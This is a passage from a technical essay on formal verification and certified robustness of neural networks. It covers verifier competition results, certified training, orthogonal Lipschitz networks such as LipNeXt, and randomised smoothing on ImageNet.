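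| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 55.0% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | 905,000–1.7 million | 45 | 80.0% | 48.9% | 2.2% |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% |

The number of parameters predicts these results poorly. PyRAT settled 83% of the cases for the largest network and 10% for the smallest. The number of inputs is a better predictor. The winner settled at least 95% of the cases on every benchmark whose networks all had at most about 400 inputs, and between 61.5% and 100% on benchmarks with larger inputs.

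The largest network in TLLVerifyBench has 67 million parameters but only two inputs. A verifier can ignore its neurons and divide the input square into smaller squares. Dividing each input range into ten pieces gives 100 squares, whereas the same approach would give 100,000 boxes for five inputs and 10³⁰⁷² for a small colour photograph. SobolBox, a tool that mainly samples inputs and cannot give real proofs, also got all 32 cases right, which suggests that sampling is unlikely to miss a failure when there are only two inputs. The parameter count is also inflated, because the designer stacked each network's many separate computation paths into one fully connected network for compatibility with most tools, which left many weights at zero.

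The cGAN benchmark is a less artificial example. Its networks generate a road scene from five numbers, one of which sets the distance to a vehicle, and then estimate that distance from the generated picture. They have up to 68 million parameters, and some contain a vision transformer. The two best tools settled 20 of the 21 cases. Verification tools can therefore handle large, modern networks when few inputs can vary.

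VGG16, a well-known image classifier from 2014, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its cases. But the input region matters as much as the network here, and the cases range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel. A change to one pixel may leave most of the neurons stable. The time limit was also longer, averaging 20 minutes per case, compared with under two minutes per image in the CIFAR-100 benchmark and half a minute for the drone controllers. These 18 proofs do not establish that tools can verify classifiers of this size against changes large enough to be useful to an attacker.

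The vision transformers in the ViT benchmark have only about 70,000 parameters, because its designers kept them narrow and just two or three layers deep. They use a simpler kind of normalisation than usual and reach about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each colour value can change by at most 1/255, the smallest possible step in an ordinary image file. Even so, the winner proved only 123 of the 200 cases. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but the designers had removed nearly every case with a counterexample, so the benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof.

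Comparing solve rates across benchmarks is also risky because the people who propose a benchmark choose its radius, time limit and cases. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, including those for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For those two, it left out images that basic linear bounds could verify, so the rates understate the share of all images that the tool can handle. The team also dropped two of the four CIFAR-100 networks it had used in 2022, to make the benchmark less demanding.

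The entrant SuperSimple shows how much verification depends on splitting problems into cases. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote it as a baseline that looks for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds, but never splits. It produced 544 proofs against the winner's 1,982, although it ran without a GPU. It proved 120 of the winner's 121 problems on the malware classifiers, but only 54 of 139 on the much smaller aircraft networks. A network with a hundred times as many parameters can therefore need far less splitting, depending on how many unstable neurons affect the answer.

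### Making the same network wider

Networks from different benchmarks differ in more than size, so Kaulen also prepared a more controlled comparison. He trained three pairs of seven-layer image classifiers. The networks in each pair have the same type of design, but one has wider layers. He trained all six by a method that rewards tight bounds, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results. The last column was added here and is the sum of the two before it.

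| Images and radius | Network | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Certified or timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

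On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, widening the network more than doubled the share of images on which the verifier ran out of time. Certified accuracy fell by almost six percentage points, although ordinary accuracy rose from 83.54% to 85.37%. Images that time out do not count as certified, so this fall does not show that the wide network was less robust.

The data do not support that conclusion. When the verifier times out on an image, the network may or may not be robust on it, so the last column gives the highest certified accuracy that unlimited time could produce. The true figure lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide one, so either could be more robust. Subtracting the last column from ordinary accuracy gives the share of test images that the network classified correctly but for which the verifier found a counterexample. This share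 is almost the same for both networks, at 10.9% for the standard one and 10.8% for the wide one.

So widening this network did not produce more known failures, but it made the verifier run out of time on images it could otherwise have settled. This is evidence that wider networks take more computing to verify, but not that they have more flaws. The 1,433 timeouts alone took 16.6 days of computing on one network, compared with 7.6 days for the standard version. Not all undecided images are robust. On one of the 60 cases that Kaulen selected from this experiment for the competition, Vibecheck found a counterexample in about four seconds, while α,β-CROWN ran out of time.

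The other two pairs show that width does not always have this effect. On TinyImageNet, the wider network had 70% more timeouts but slightly higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, timeouts barely changed.

That last result is surprising because a larger radius usually makes more neurons unstable. The explanation is probably that Kaulen trained each network for the radius at which he tested it, and a network must keep its bounds much tighter to pass at 8/255 than at 2/255. Few images are then hard to decide, because most have either an easy proof or an easy counterexample. Training for the larger radius also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, from about 84% to about 58%.

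The experiment tested only two widths per setting, which is too few to determine whether verification time grows in proportion to width or much faster. A timeout also gives only a lower bound of 1,000 seconds on the time a case needed. And a wider network learns a different function, so some of the difference in verification time may come from the function instead of the network's size.

### Adding and removing unstable neurons

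Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University separate a network's size from its function with a program called ReluSplitter, which makes stable neurons unstable without changing the network's outputs.

The idea rests on a simple identity. Any number *u* equals ReLU(*u*) − ReLU(−*u*). Suppose a neuron's sum *z* always lies between 0.3 and 0.9, so that the neuron is always on and outputs *z*. The same output is

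*z* = 0.6 + ReLU(*z* − 0.6) − ReLU(0.6 − *z*).

Both new neurons are unstable because *z* − 0.6 can be positive or negative. The network still computes the same function, but the verifier now has to handle two unstable neurons instead of none.

In the 2026 competition, the ReluSplitter benchmark mixed original networks with destabilised versions of them, and allowed three times as long to verify the destabilised ones. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 cases, PyRAT settled 78%, and SuperSimple, which cannot split, settled 43%. A strong verifier can thus handle some artificial complexity, at least in networks of up to 625,000 parameters. The destabilising technique also shows that two networks can give identical answers on every input and yet differ in how hard they are to verify, so a measure of complexity for verification has to describe how a network is written as well as how it behaves.

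Conversely, turning unstable neurons into stable ones makes verification easier. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), stabilising *m* neurons in a ReLU network divides the worst-case number of cases by 2ᵐ.

A verifier can achieve some of this without changing the network. In the two-neuron example, requiring the first neuron to be off also switched off the second. The *Clip-and-Verify* method finds such effects systematically by using existing constraints to narrow the ranges of other neurons. The α,β-CROWN team added it to its tool in 2025 and, according to Kaulen and colleagues, reported that it cut problem size and running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural controllers.

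Another approach is to train the network to have fewer unstable neurons. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2019), Kai Xiao and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective. They computed a lower and an upper limit on each neuron's sum, and the penalty was larger when the two had opposite signs. They also removed small weights from the network, which alone made some intractable problems tractable. The stability penalty then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

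Training for stability gives up some of the flexibility that makes networks useful. If every neuron were stable throughout a region, the network would be linear there, and a linear function may not be able to separate the images in that region correctly. Pruning after training produces a new network. A proof about that network does not carry over to the original, so an operator has to deploy the pruned version and accept any loss of accuracy.

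These methods make verification time depend less on network size. A designer who adds a million parameters but keeps the neurons stable over the relevant inputs may add few cases to check. The computation for each bound still grows with the network, but much more slowly than 2ᵏ.

### Treating a network as ordinary software

A network is also a program, so tools that verify software can be tried on it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight automated software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C. The code ranged from single mathematical functions to complete networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and the correct answer for each piece was known in advance. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer in 11% of cases, an incorrect answer in 3%, and no verdict in the rest.

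The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. In a part of the study that varied width and depth, a verifier called ESBMC solved only the six simplest instances. Many of the tools did not fully support mathematical functions such as tanh, and supplying explicit code for these functions helped little.

Software verifiers attempt a harder task than specialised neural network verifiers because they reason about the rounded arithmetic that a computer performs, while most of the specialised tools treat numbers as exact. A proof about exact numbers can miss the effects of rounding even in one neuron. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, *x*/(1 + |*x*|), never decreases as *x* grows, but its usual 32-bit version gives 0.9375 at *x* = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a very slightly larger *x*.

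The gap is large even allowing for the harder task. Specialised verifiers can handle some networks with more than a million neurons, partly because they use the regular structure of layers. A general verifier has to work through a long series of multiplications and additions, in which almost every result depends on all the earlier ones. A densely connected network also has few of the module boundaries that make software proofs easier. General verifiers are improving, though. An earlier version of the benchmark led to large gains for most of the tools between 2023 and 2024, and the benchmark code has been part of the main software verification contest since its 2026 edition.

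### A verifier written by AI

Vibecheck came second in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It settled 3,108 cases to the winner's 3,164, and the organisers found no wrong answers among them. Bak, who also helps run the competition, had already developed a verifier called nnenum by conventional means, and an updated version of it came eleventh.

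Vibecheck mostly uses established methods, such as linear bounds with tuned slopes, although its developers think its GPU program for splitting may be new. AI has therefore made it much cheaper to build a good verifier. It is less clear whether AI will also slow the growth in computing time. On the 60 cases from Kaulen's classifiers, Vibecheck settled 33 and α,β-CROWN settled 38, while no tool settled 21 of them.

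## Networks trained or built to be certified

The verifiers described so far try to prove something about a finished network. Designers can also produce a network that is easier to verify. One approach, certified training, adjusts the weights until a simple method can bound the outputs tightly enough to be useful. The other builds the network from layers that cannot amplify a change in their input, so that a certificate can be computed from the output scores alone.

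### Training against the bound

Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the correct label scores badly against the others. For robustness, the relevant loss is the highest that any input within the radius can produce. Calculating it exactly is as hard as complete verification, so researchers approximate it.

Adversarial training runs an attack at each step and minimises the loss on the altered input that the attack finds. The attack may miss the worst input within the allowed radius, so this loss can be lower than the worst-case loss. Certified training usually relies on interval bound propagation, which computes a lower bound on the correct label's score and an upper bound on each other label's score for all inputs within the radius. The loss calculated from these bounds is never below the worst-case loss, but it may be far above it.

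Training with a loss based on intervals penalises large weights that cancel each other out. For example, a network can compute a positive *x* as ReLU(3*x*) − ReLU(2*x*). If *x* lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so does the output. Interval propagation puts the first term between 2.7 and 3.3 and the second between 1.8 and 2.2, so it puts the output between 0.5 and 1.5, a range five times as wide as the true range. A network that computes ReLU(*x*) has the same outputs and an exact interval. An ordinary loss is the same for both networks, but a loss based on intervals penalises the first for its wider interval.

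These errors compound from layer to layer. If three stages each widened the range fivefold, the result would be 125 times too wide. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) cites earlier findings that the error of interval bounds grows exponentially with depth, and a proposal to make such networks wider instead of deeper.

Training can greatly affect how often a network's robustness can be proved. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compared two networks with the same seven-layer design on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. The adversarially trained network classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, and 73.3% stayed correct under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. For this network, a complete verifier given up to ten minutes per image certified 1.2% of the first 500 images. The network with certified training classified 81.6% correctly,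 or 70.7% under attack, and the verifier certified 64.4%. The two networks are the same size and resist attacks almost equally well, so neither size nor fragility can explain the difference in certification.

Adversarial training does not always have this result. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, De Palma certified 17.4% of the first 500 images for the adversarially trained network. Mao and colleagues report about 0% for a similar network, but they tested only ten images.

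### Why loose bounds train better networks

Several groups found that the linear bounds verifiers use work worse in training than interval bounds, even though linear bounds are tighter. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They trained one network design on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a different kind of bound each time. At radius 0.3, training with intervals gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%, while training with the linear bounds of CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, gave 70.2%. On an ordinarily trained network, CROWN's bounds were much tighter than intervals.

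They also proved that a perfect training procedure would not have this problem. With the weights that give the highest certified accuracy under the looser bounds, a strictly tighter method certifies at least the same images, so its best result cannot be lower. The problem must therefore arise in the search for good weights.

Jovanović and colleagues identified two obstacles to training with tighter bounds. Some of these bounds respond to changes in the weights in a complicated way, and some are discontinuous. CROWN, for example, bounds an unstable neuron's output from below with either the line 0 or the line *z*, where *z* is the neuron's input, depending on which end of the input range is further from zero. If *z* runs from −1.00 to 1.01, CROWN uses *z*, and the lower limit is −1. If a slight change in the weights shifts the range to between −1.01 and 1.00, CROWN uses 0, and the limit jumps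 to 0. Gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, which doesn't reflect such jumps. Modifying the bounds to remove one obstacle often made the other worse.

Most later methods keep the intervals and use them sparingly. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and others introduced in 2024, mixes the two losses:

loss = (1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (loss from intervals).

The weight α can be very small. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 in a closely related method on TinyImageNet. As they lowered α, ordinary accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

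Networks trained this way are more accurate, but interval bounds alone no longer certify many of their images, so verifiers must again search through cases, which is slow. Ladner and colleagues describe complete verification as an increasingly serious bottleneck even for these networks, which is why their competition used them to compare widths. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, took 1,311 hours to verify their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours without changing which networks came out best. They recommend training networks that are quick to verify instead of continually raising the time limit.

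### How much accuracy a proof costs

Part of the reported progress in certified training came from uneven tuning. Mao and colleagues implemented the main methods in one library, fixed bugs in existing code and tuned every method. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, this cut MTL-IBP's lead over plain interval training from 10.4 to 8.4 percentage points of certified accuracy. At radius 8/255, the lead was only 0.1 points.

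Kaulen and colleagues searched for the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy that each method can reach. Plain interval training was competitive at the larger radius, where they found only marginal progress since the method's invention. They also criticised the common practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test images. They followed it in their main comparison for consistency with earlier work, but when they chose settings on separate images, every trade-off curve was worse. Published certified accuracies are therefore somewhat too high as estimates for new images.

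The next table breaks down the accuracy lost in obtaining a guarantee, in percentages of test images. The ordinary accuracies come from Mao and colleagues. The other figures come from Melis and colleagues, who trained each certified network partly to imitate the adversarially trained one, a technique called distillation.

| Images and radius | Ordinary network: accuracy | Adversarially trained: accuracy | Adversarially trained: under attack | Certified training: accuracy | Certified training: under attack | Certified training: certified |
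|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 72.4 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3 | 73.6 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 33.2 | 40.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 |

At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers accuracy by about 18 points, and making the network provable lowers it by about 20 more, for a total of about 38. At radius 2/255, the first drop is under 3 points and the second is more than 9. But little uncertainty remains about how robust the certified networks are, because the share of images still classified correctly under attack is at most 3.3 points above the share with a proof.

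The accuracy lost to certification also depends on the task. On MNIST at radius 0.1, Melis and colleagues certified 98.5% of the images, and their network was only a quarter of a percentage point less accurate than an ordinary one. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's method reached 28.6% accuracy and certified 14.1% of the images at radius 1/255.

Melis and colleagues report the highest certified accuracy among the ReLU networks they compared, but their average lead on the two photo datasets is only 0.37 percentage points, and tuning can produce a larger difference. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the standard-width network in the competition's comparison, trained with the older MTL-IBP, had higher certified and ordinary accuracy than theirs.

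At radius 8/255, SortNet does better than all of these, certifying 40.4% with an accuracy of 54.8%. It has no ReLUs and cannot amplify a change measured in the L∞ norm. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this radius. At the smaller radii, however, SortNet does much worse than certified training, certifying 56.9% on CIFAR-10 and 18.2% on TinyImageNet.

### A limit on amplification

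SortNet belongs to the second approach, which fixes the network's Lipschitz constant in advance. Most work of this kind uses the L2 norm. The smallest move that closes the margin *g*, the gap between the two highest scores, lowers the first score by *g*/2 and raises the second by *g*/2, and the length of that move is *g*/√2. This accounts for the √2 in the certified radius of a network with constant *L*, which is

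*g* / (√2 · *L*).

With *L* = 1 and a margin of 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, here between 0 and 1. The radius covers a change of 0.64 to one of them, or of about 0.011 (roughly three brightness levels in an 8-bit image file) to all of them at once.

*L* is hard to determine. If one layer can triple a change and the next can double it, the two together can multiply it by at most six. Multiplying the constants of all the layers therefore gives an upper limit on *L*, but for an ordinary network this limit is usually too high to be useful.

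Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant of the pair is 1. For twenty layers alternating this way, the product of the layers' constants is 2²⁰, or about a million, while the true constant is still 1. With a margin of 10, the certified radius is 0.000007 using the product, but would be 7 using the true constant.

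A large margin also does not help if the network's Lipschitz constant is unknown. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues measured a margin of 10.2 for an ordinary network with 56 layers, but changing the image by about 0.07 in the right direction reduced the margin to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

Orthogonal layers keep the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants from growing with depth. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so each layer's constant is exactly 1, and so is the product for any number of such layers. Layers that shrink changes would also keep the product at or below 1, but they could destroy the signal. If each of 32 layers halved some part of the signal, less than a four-billionth of that part would remain.

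A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not in itself limit which decisions a network can make. Dividing all the scores by 32 turns a network with constant 32 into one with constant 1 that gives the same answers. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rescaling divides the margin and the constant equally, so the certified radius stays the same. The constant matters during training, when the loss rewards large margins and the network must produce them without amplifying its input. In the paper's experiments, a network trained with a constant of 1 was much less accurate than one trained with a constant of 32. It proposes adjusting the constant during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. This gives a principled way to balance accuracy against robustness, but does not remove the trade-off between them.

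### LipNeXt and its scaling

Until recently, most networks of this kind had at most a few tens of millions of parameters, and larger ones performed little better. Keeping the matrices orthogonal took a lot of computation. An ordinary training step breaks orthogonality, so many designs recomputed each orthogonal matrix from other parameters whenever the network ran.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduced a way to keep matrices orthogonal with less computation and used it to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Each training step multiplies an orthogonal matrix by a small rotation, which is also orthogonal, so the product stays orthogonal. Calculating a rotation exactly is slow, but for small steps the first few terms of a series are accurate enough. Once per pass through the training data, the procedure replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove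 accumulated errors.

The network must also combine information from neighbouring pixels. Image classifiers usually do this with convolutions, which are small filters that slide across the picture. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution acting on one channel (one of the parallel pictures inside the network) preserves length only if it shifts the whole picture by a fixed number of pixels, possibly with a change of sign, so they replaced convolutions with these shifts. Each layer applies an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel in various directions, and applies the inverse of that matrix. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

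To study the effect of size, Hu and colleagues trained networks on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and certified them at an L2 radius of 1. The approximate parameter counts in the table follow from the two square matrices in each layer. The network in the third row belongs to both series.

| Parameters | Widened, 32 layers: accuracy | Widened, 32 layers: certified | Deepened, width 2,048: accuracy | Deepened, width 2,048: certified |
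|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 128 million | 43.5% | 24.5% | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Quadrupling the width, from 1,024 to 4,096, multiplied the number of parameters by 16 and raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the parameters added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of slowing. But at that rate, getting from 30% to 60% would take about 17 more doublings, or a network around 100,000 times as large.

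Depth helped less, and appeared not to help at all beyond 64 layers. The limit at 64 layers is uncertain because the paper gives two results for the network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048. That network certifies 26.8% in the series on depth and 28.9% in a separate comparison of billion-parameter networks. If the second figure is right, depth still helped beyond 64 layers. Either way, 32 layers worked best at a billion parameters.

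Widening the networks made them more accurate but did not make their correct answers noticeably more robust. Of the images classified correctly, 57% were certified for the smallest network and 58% for the largest. Size therefore raised certified accuracy almost entirely by making more answers correct. Contrary to the flaw claim, it did not make correct answers more fragile.

On all of ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter network certified 22.4% of the images at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier network with 51 million parameters. The two also differ in design, so the gain cannot be attributed to size alone. At the smaller radius of 36/255, the new network certified 41.2%, only half a point more than BRONet, an earlier design 1/23 its size. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, had reached 40.7% using extra images made by an image generator. The large network has about 40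 times as many parameters as LiResNet, but training it took only 3.4 times as long per pass through the data on equivalent hardware.

On CIFAR-10, a larger network was not better at every radius. Without extra data, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% and certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%. But certified accuracy fell from 59.2% to 58.8% at 72/255 and from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because CIFAR-10 has too few images for such a large network. When they added generated images, a network of 512 million parameters did better than one of 256 million at every radius.

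A network's size and its training set have to grow together. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the law of robustness, under which fitting more examples smoothly requires more parameters.

### Small radii and missing architectures

These guarantees cover small changes. An L2 change of size 1, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each colour value by 0.0026, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The same change concentrated in one pixel could move one of its colour values from minimum to maximum. Even with guarantees this limited, the two-billion-parameter network classifies only 41.0% of ImageNet correctly, or 57.0% when trained for the smaller radius, whereas ordinary classifiers exceed 80%. On CIFAR-10 the loss of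 accuracy is now much smaller. With generated images, LipNeXt reached an accuracy of 92.7% and certified 81.7% at radius 36/255.

The method also does not extend easily to transformers. Their central operation, attention, compares parts of the input by multiplying them together, and no single constant limits how much a product amplifies a change. Raising *x* by 0.1 increases *x*² by 0.21 when *x* is 1, but by about 20 when *x* is 100. LipNeXt avoids attention for this reason. Some substitutes for attention do have a Lipschitz constant. One compares distances instead of products, but its constant grows with the size of the text or image. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

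Theory suggests that complexity is a serious obstacle to certification but not a complete one. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) examines a single attention head, the basic unit of a transformer, when its inputs can vary within given limits. Exact certification is NP-hard even with two tokens (pieces of the transformer's input) if the head's query, which helps determine how much weight each token gets, can vary too. But the paper also derives Lipschitz and interval bounds for attention that do not grow with the length of the input.

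Other tasks have proved easier. *LipSSD* (2026) uses orthogonal layers for object detection, in which a network must both locate and name things in a picture.

A certificate is only as reliable as the arithmetic behind it. Many programs estimate a layer's constant with a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an attack on one such program, which certified 98.42% of MNIST at radius 1.58 even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. They also worry about LipNeXt, which is trained with low-precision numbers. If each of a hundred successive multiplications amplified a change by 0.1% more than it should, the true constant would be 1.105, and a certificate for radius 1 would be valid only to about 0.90. Computing a careful upper limit on the constant once after training would remove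 this doubt.

### A simple constraint on a large object

These networks are strong evidence, at least for local robustness, against the claim that complexity makes assurance take too much computation. A certificate needs only one run of the network, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The work of checking that the matrices are orthogonal grows somewhat faster. A matrix of width *n* has *n*² weights and takes about *n*³ multiplications to check, so quadrupling the width gives 16 times the parameters and 64 times the work. But each network needs this check only once, and for a width of 4,096 a graphics processor can do it in a fraction of a second per matrix.

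The effort stays low because the proof is modular in the way Heiser's arithmetic for software requires. Every layer has the same short specification, that it must not amplify a change in its input, and each layer can be checked without looking at the others. If all the layers satisfy it, so does the network, so nobody has to examine how pairs of layers interact. No such simple rule covers the dependencies inside the seL4 kernel.

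The result also supports the reasoning behind the maxim, especially Yudkowsky's demand for a simple security argument. A certificate from LipNeXt depends on a list of orthogonal matrices, a few fixed operations and one subtraction. The proof holds whatever the billion parameters have learned within those limits. In this respect the network resembles a large system with a small trusted base, although the constraint applies to every layer instead of isolating most of them.

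Whether there is a ceiling depends on how much assurance counts as useful. Doubts about arithmetic aside, LipNeXt provides valid certificates at two billion parameters, so any size limit on certification itself cannot be lower than that. But if a useful image classifier must certify most ImageNet photographs at radius 1, no network described here qualifies. The obstacle is accuracy under the constraint, since even a proof for every correct answer would cover only 41% of the images.

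## Guarantees by random sampling

LipNeXt and similar networks lose accuracy because every layer has to satisfy a constraint. Randomised smoothing, which puts no constraint on the network, runs it on many randomly disturbed copies of an input, takes a vote, and derives a guarantee from the vote count. Earlier work had proved loose guarantees of this kind, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the tightest one that the votes alone can support.

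### From votes to a radius

To certify an image, the procedure adds Gaussian noise, shifting each number in the image by a separate random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The network (the "base classifier") labels the noisy copy. The procedure repeats this with fresh noise, usually 10,000 or 100,000 times, and the most common label becomes the answer of a new system, the smoothed classifier.

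Let *p* be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy. Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a large network, but the votes give a lower limit on it that holds with a chosen confidence, usually 99.9%. If that limit is above one half, no change smaller than

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

in the L2 norm can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, with the lower limit standing in for *p*. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a bell-curve variable lies less than *z* standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99 give a radius of about 1.16.

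The proof looks for the base classifier that would make an attack easiest. Picture the noisy copies as a cloud around the image, with 99% of the cloud in the region labelled "cat". An attacker who alters the image moves the whole cloud. Cohen and colleagues showed that the cat region loses votes fastest if its boundary is a flat wall at right angles to the move. Against such a wall, a move of length *m* lowers the vote share from *p* to

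Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *m*/σ).

With σ = 0.5, a move of 0.5 leaves 91% of the votes for "cat", and a move of 1.16 leaves half. No other boundary leaves fewer votes, however many parameters the network has and whatever it has learned, so the proof needs no assumptions about the base classifier.

Smoothing can also be seen as a way to give any network a known Lipschitz constant. When the input changes, Φ⁻¹ of a label's vote share changes by at most 1/σ times the size of the input change.

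The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an L2 norm of about 194, compared with a certified radius of 1.16. The base classifier therefore has to recognise very noisy images, and most of the later progress has come from making it better at this.

### What the samples cost

The formula for the radius does not depend on parameter count, depth or the number of unstable neurons. Two networks that receive the same votes from the same number of samples get the same certificate, even if one is a thousand times as large. Each sample takes one run of the network, so total computation grows only in proportion to the computation per run. For local robustness, this contradicts the claim about computation more broadly than the Lipschitz networks did, because it applies to networks not designed for certification.

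Certification by sampling is nevertheless slow, because it runs the network many times per input, whereas LipNeXt needs only one run per image. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 samples, using ResNet-50, a network of about 25 million parameters. At that rate, certifying 50,000 photographs takes more than 1,500 hours of GPU time. *RRISE* (2026) cites this figure as its reason for seeking to estimate the radius without new sampling for every input.

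Large radii are especially expensive. Even if all *n* votes agree, *p* could be slightly below 1. With an error rate of α, unanimous votes show only that *p* is at least α^(1/*n*), so the radius cannot exceed

σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/*n*)).

For α = 0.001, this limit is 1.5σ with 100 samples, 3.2σ with 10,000, 3.8σ with 100,000 and about 4.4σ with a million. The limit applies even to a perfectly robust network that gives every input the same label.

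Modest radii need far fewer samples. If σ = 0.5 and 99% of the votes agree, as before, 100,000 samples certify a radius of 1.15, 1,000 certify 0.99 and 100 certify 0.67. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual are enough, with minimal loss. In this example, using 100 times fewer samples shrinks the radius by 14%, which many users might accept, but using 1,000 times fewer shrinks it by 41%.

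### Results on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) avoided this special training in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by putting a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser was a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. Both networks were publicly available, and they changed neither. The theorem still applied because the denoiser and classifier together count as one base classifier.

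This worked well at small radii, but with heavy noise the denoiser sometimes added details that belonged to a different kind of object. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025) searched for noise that the denoiser handled especially badly and retrained the classifier on the resulting images. Lei, Berner and colleagues (*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, 2025) instead trained one network to denoise and classify in a single step.

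The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent, using the best noise level for each L2 radius.

| Year | Networks (parameters) | Samples per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ResNet-50 (25 million) | 100,000 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| 2022 | Denoiser (552 million) and classifier (305 million) | 10,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
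| 2025 | Single network for both jobs | 100,000 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | not given |
| 2025 | Denoiser (552 million) and retrained classifier (87 million) | 10,000 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

These results are far above LipNeXt's 22.4% at radius 1, but LipNeXt's figure is still the better one for anyone who needs a certificate without sampling. The last row is less certain than the others because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 photographs. The true value behind its 64% could easily be anywhere from 54% to 73%.

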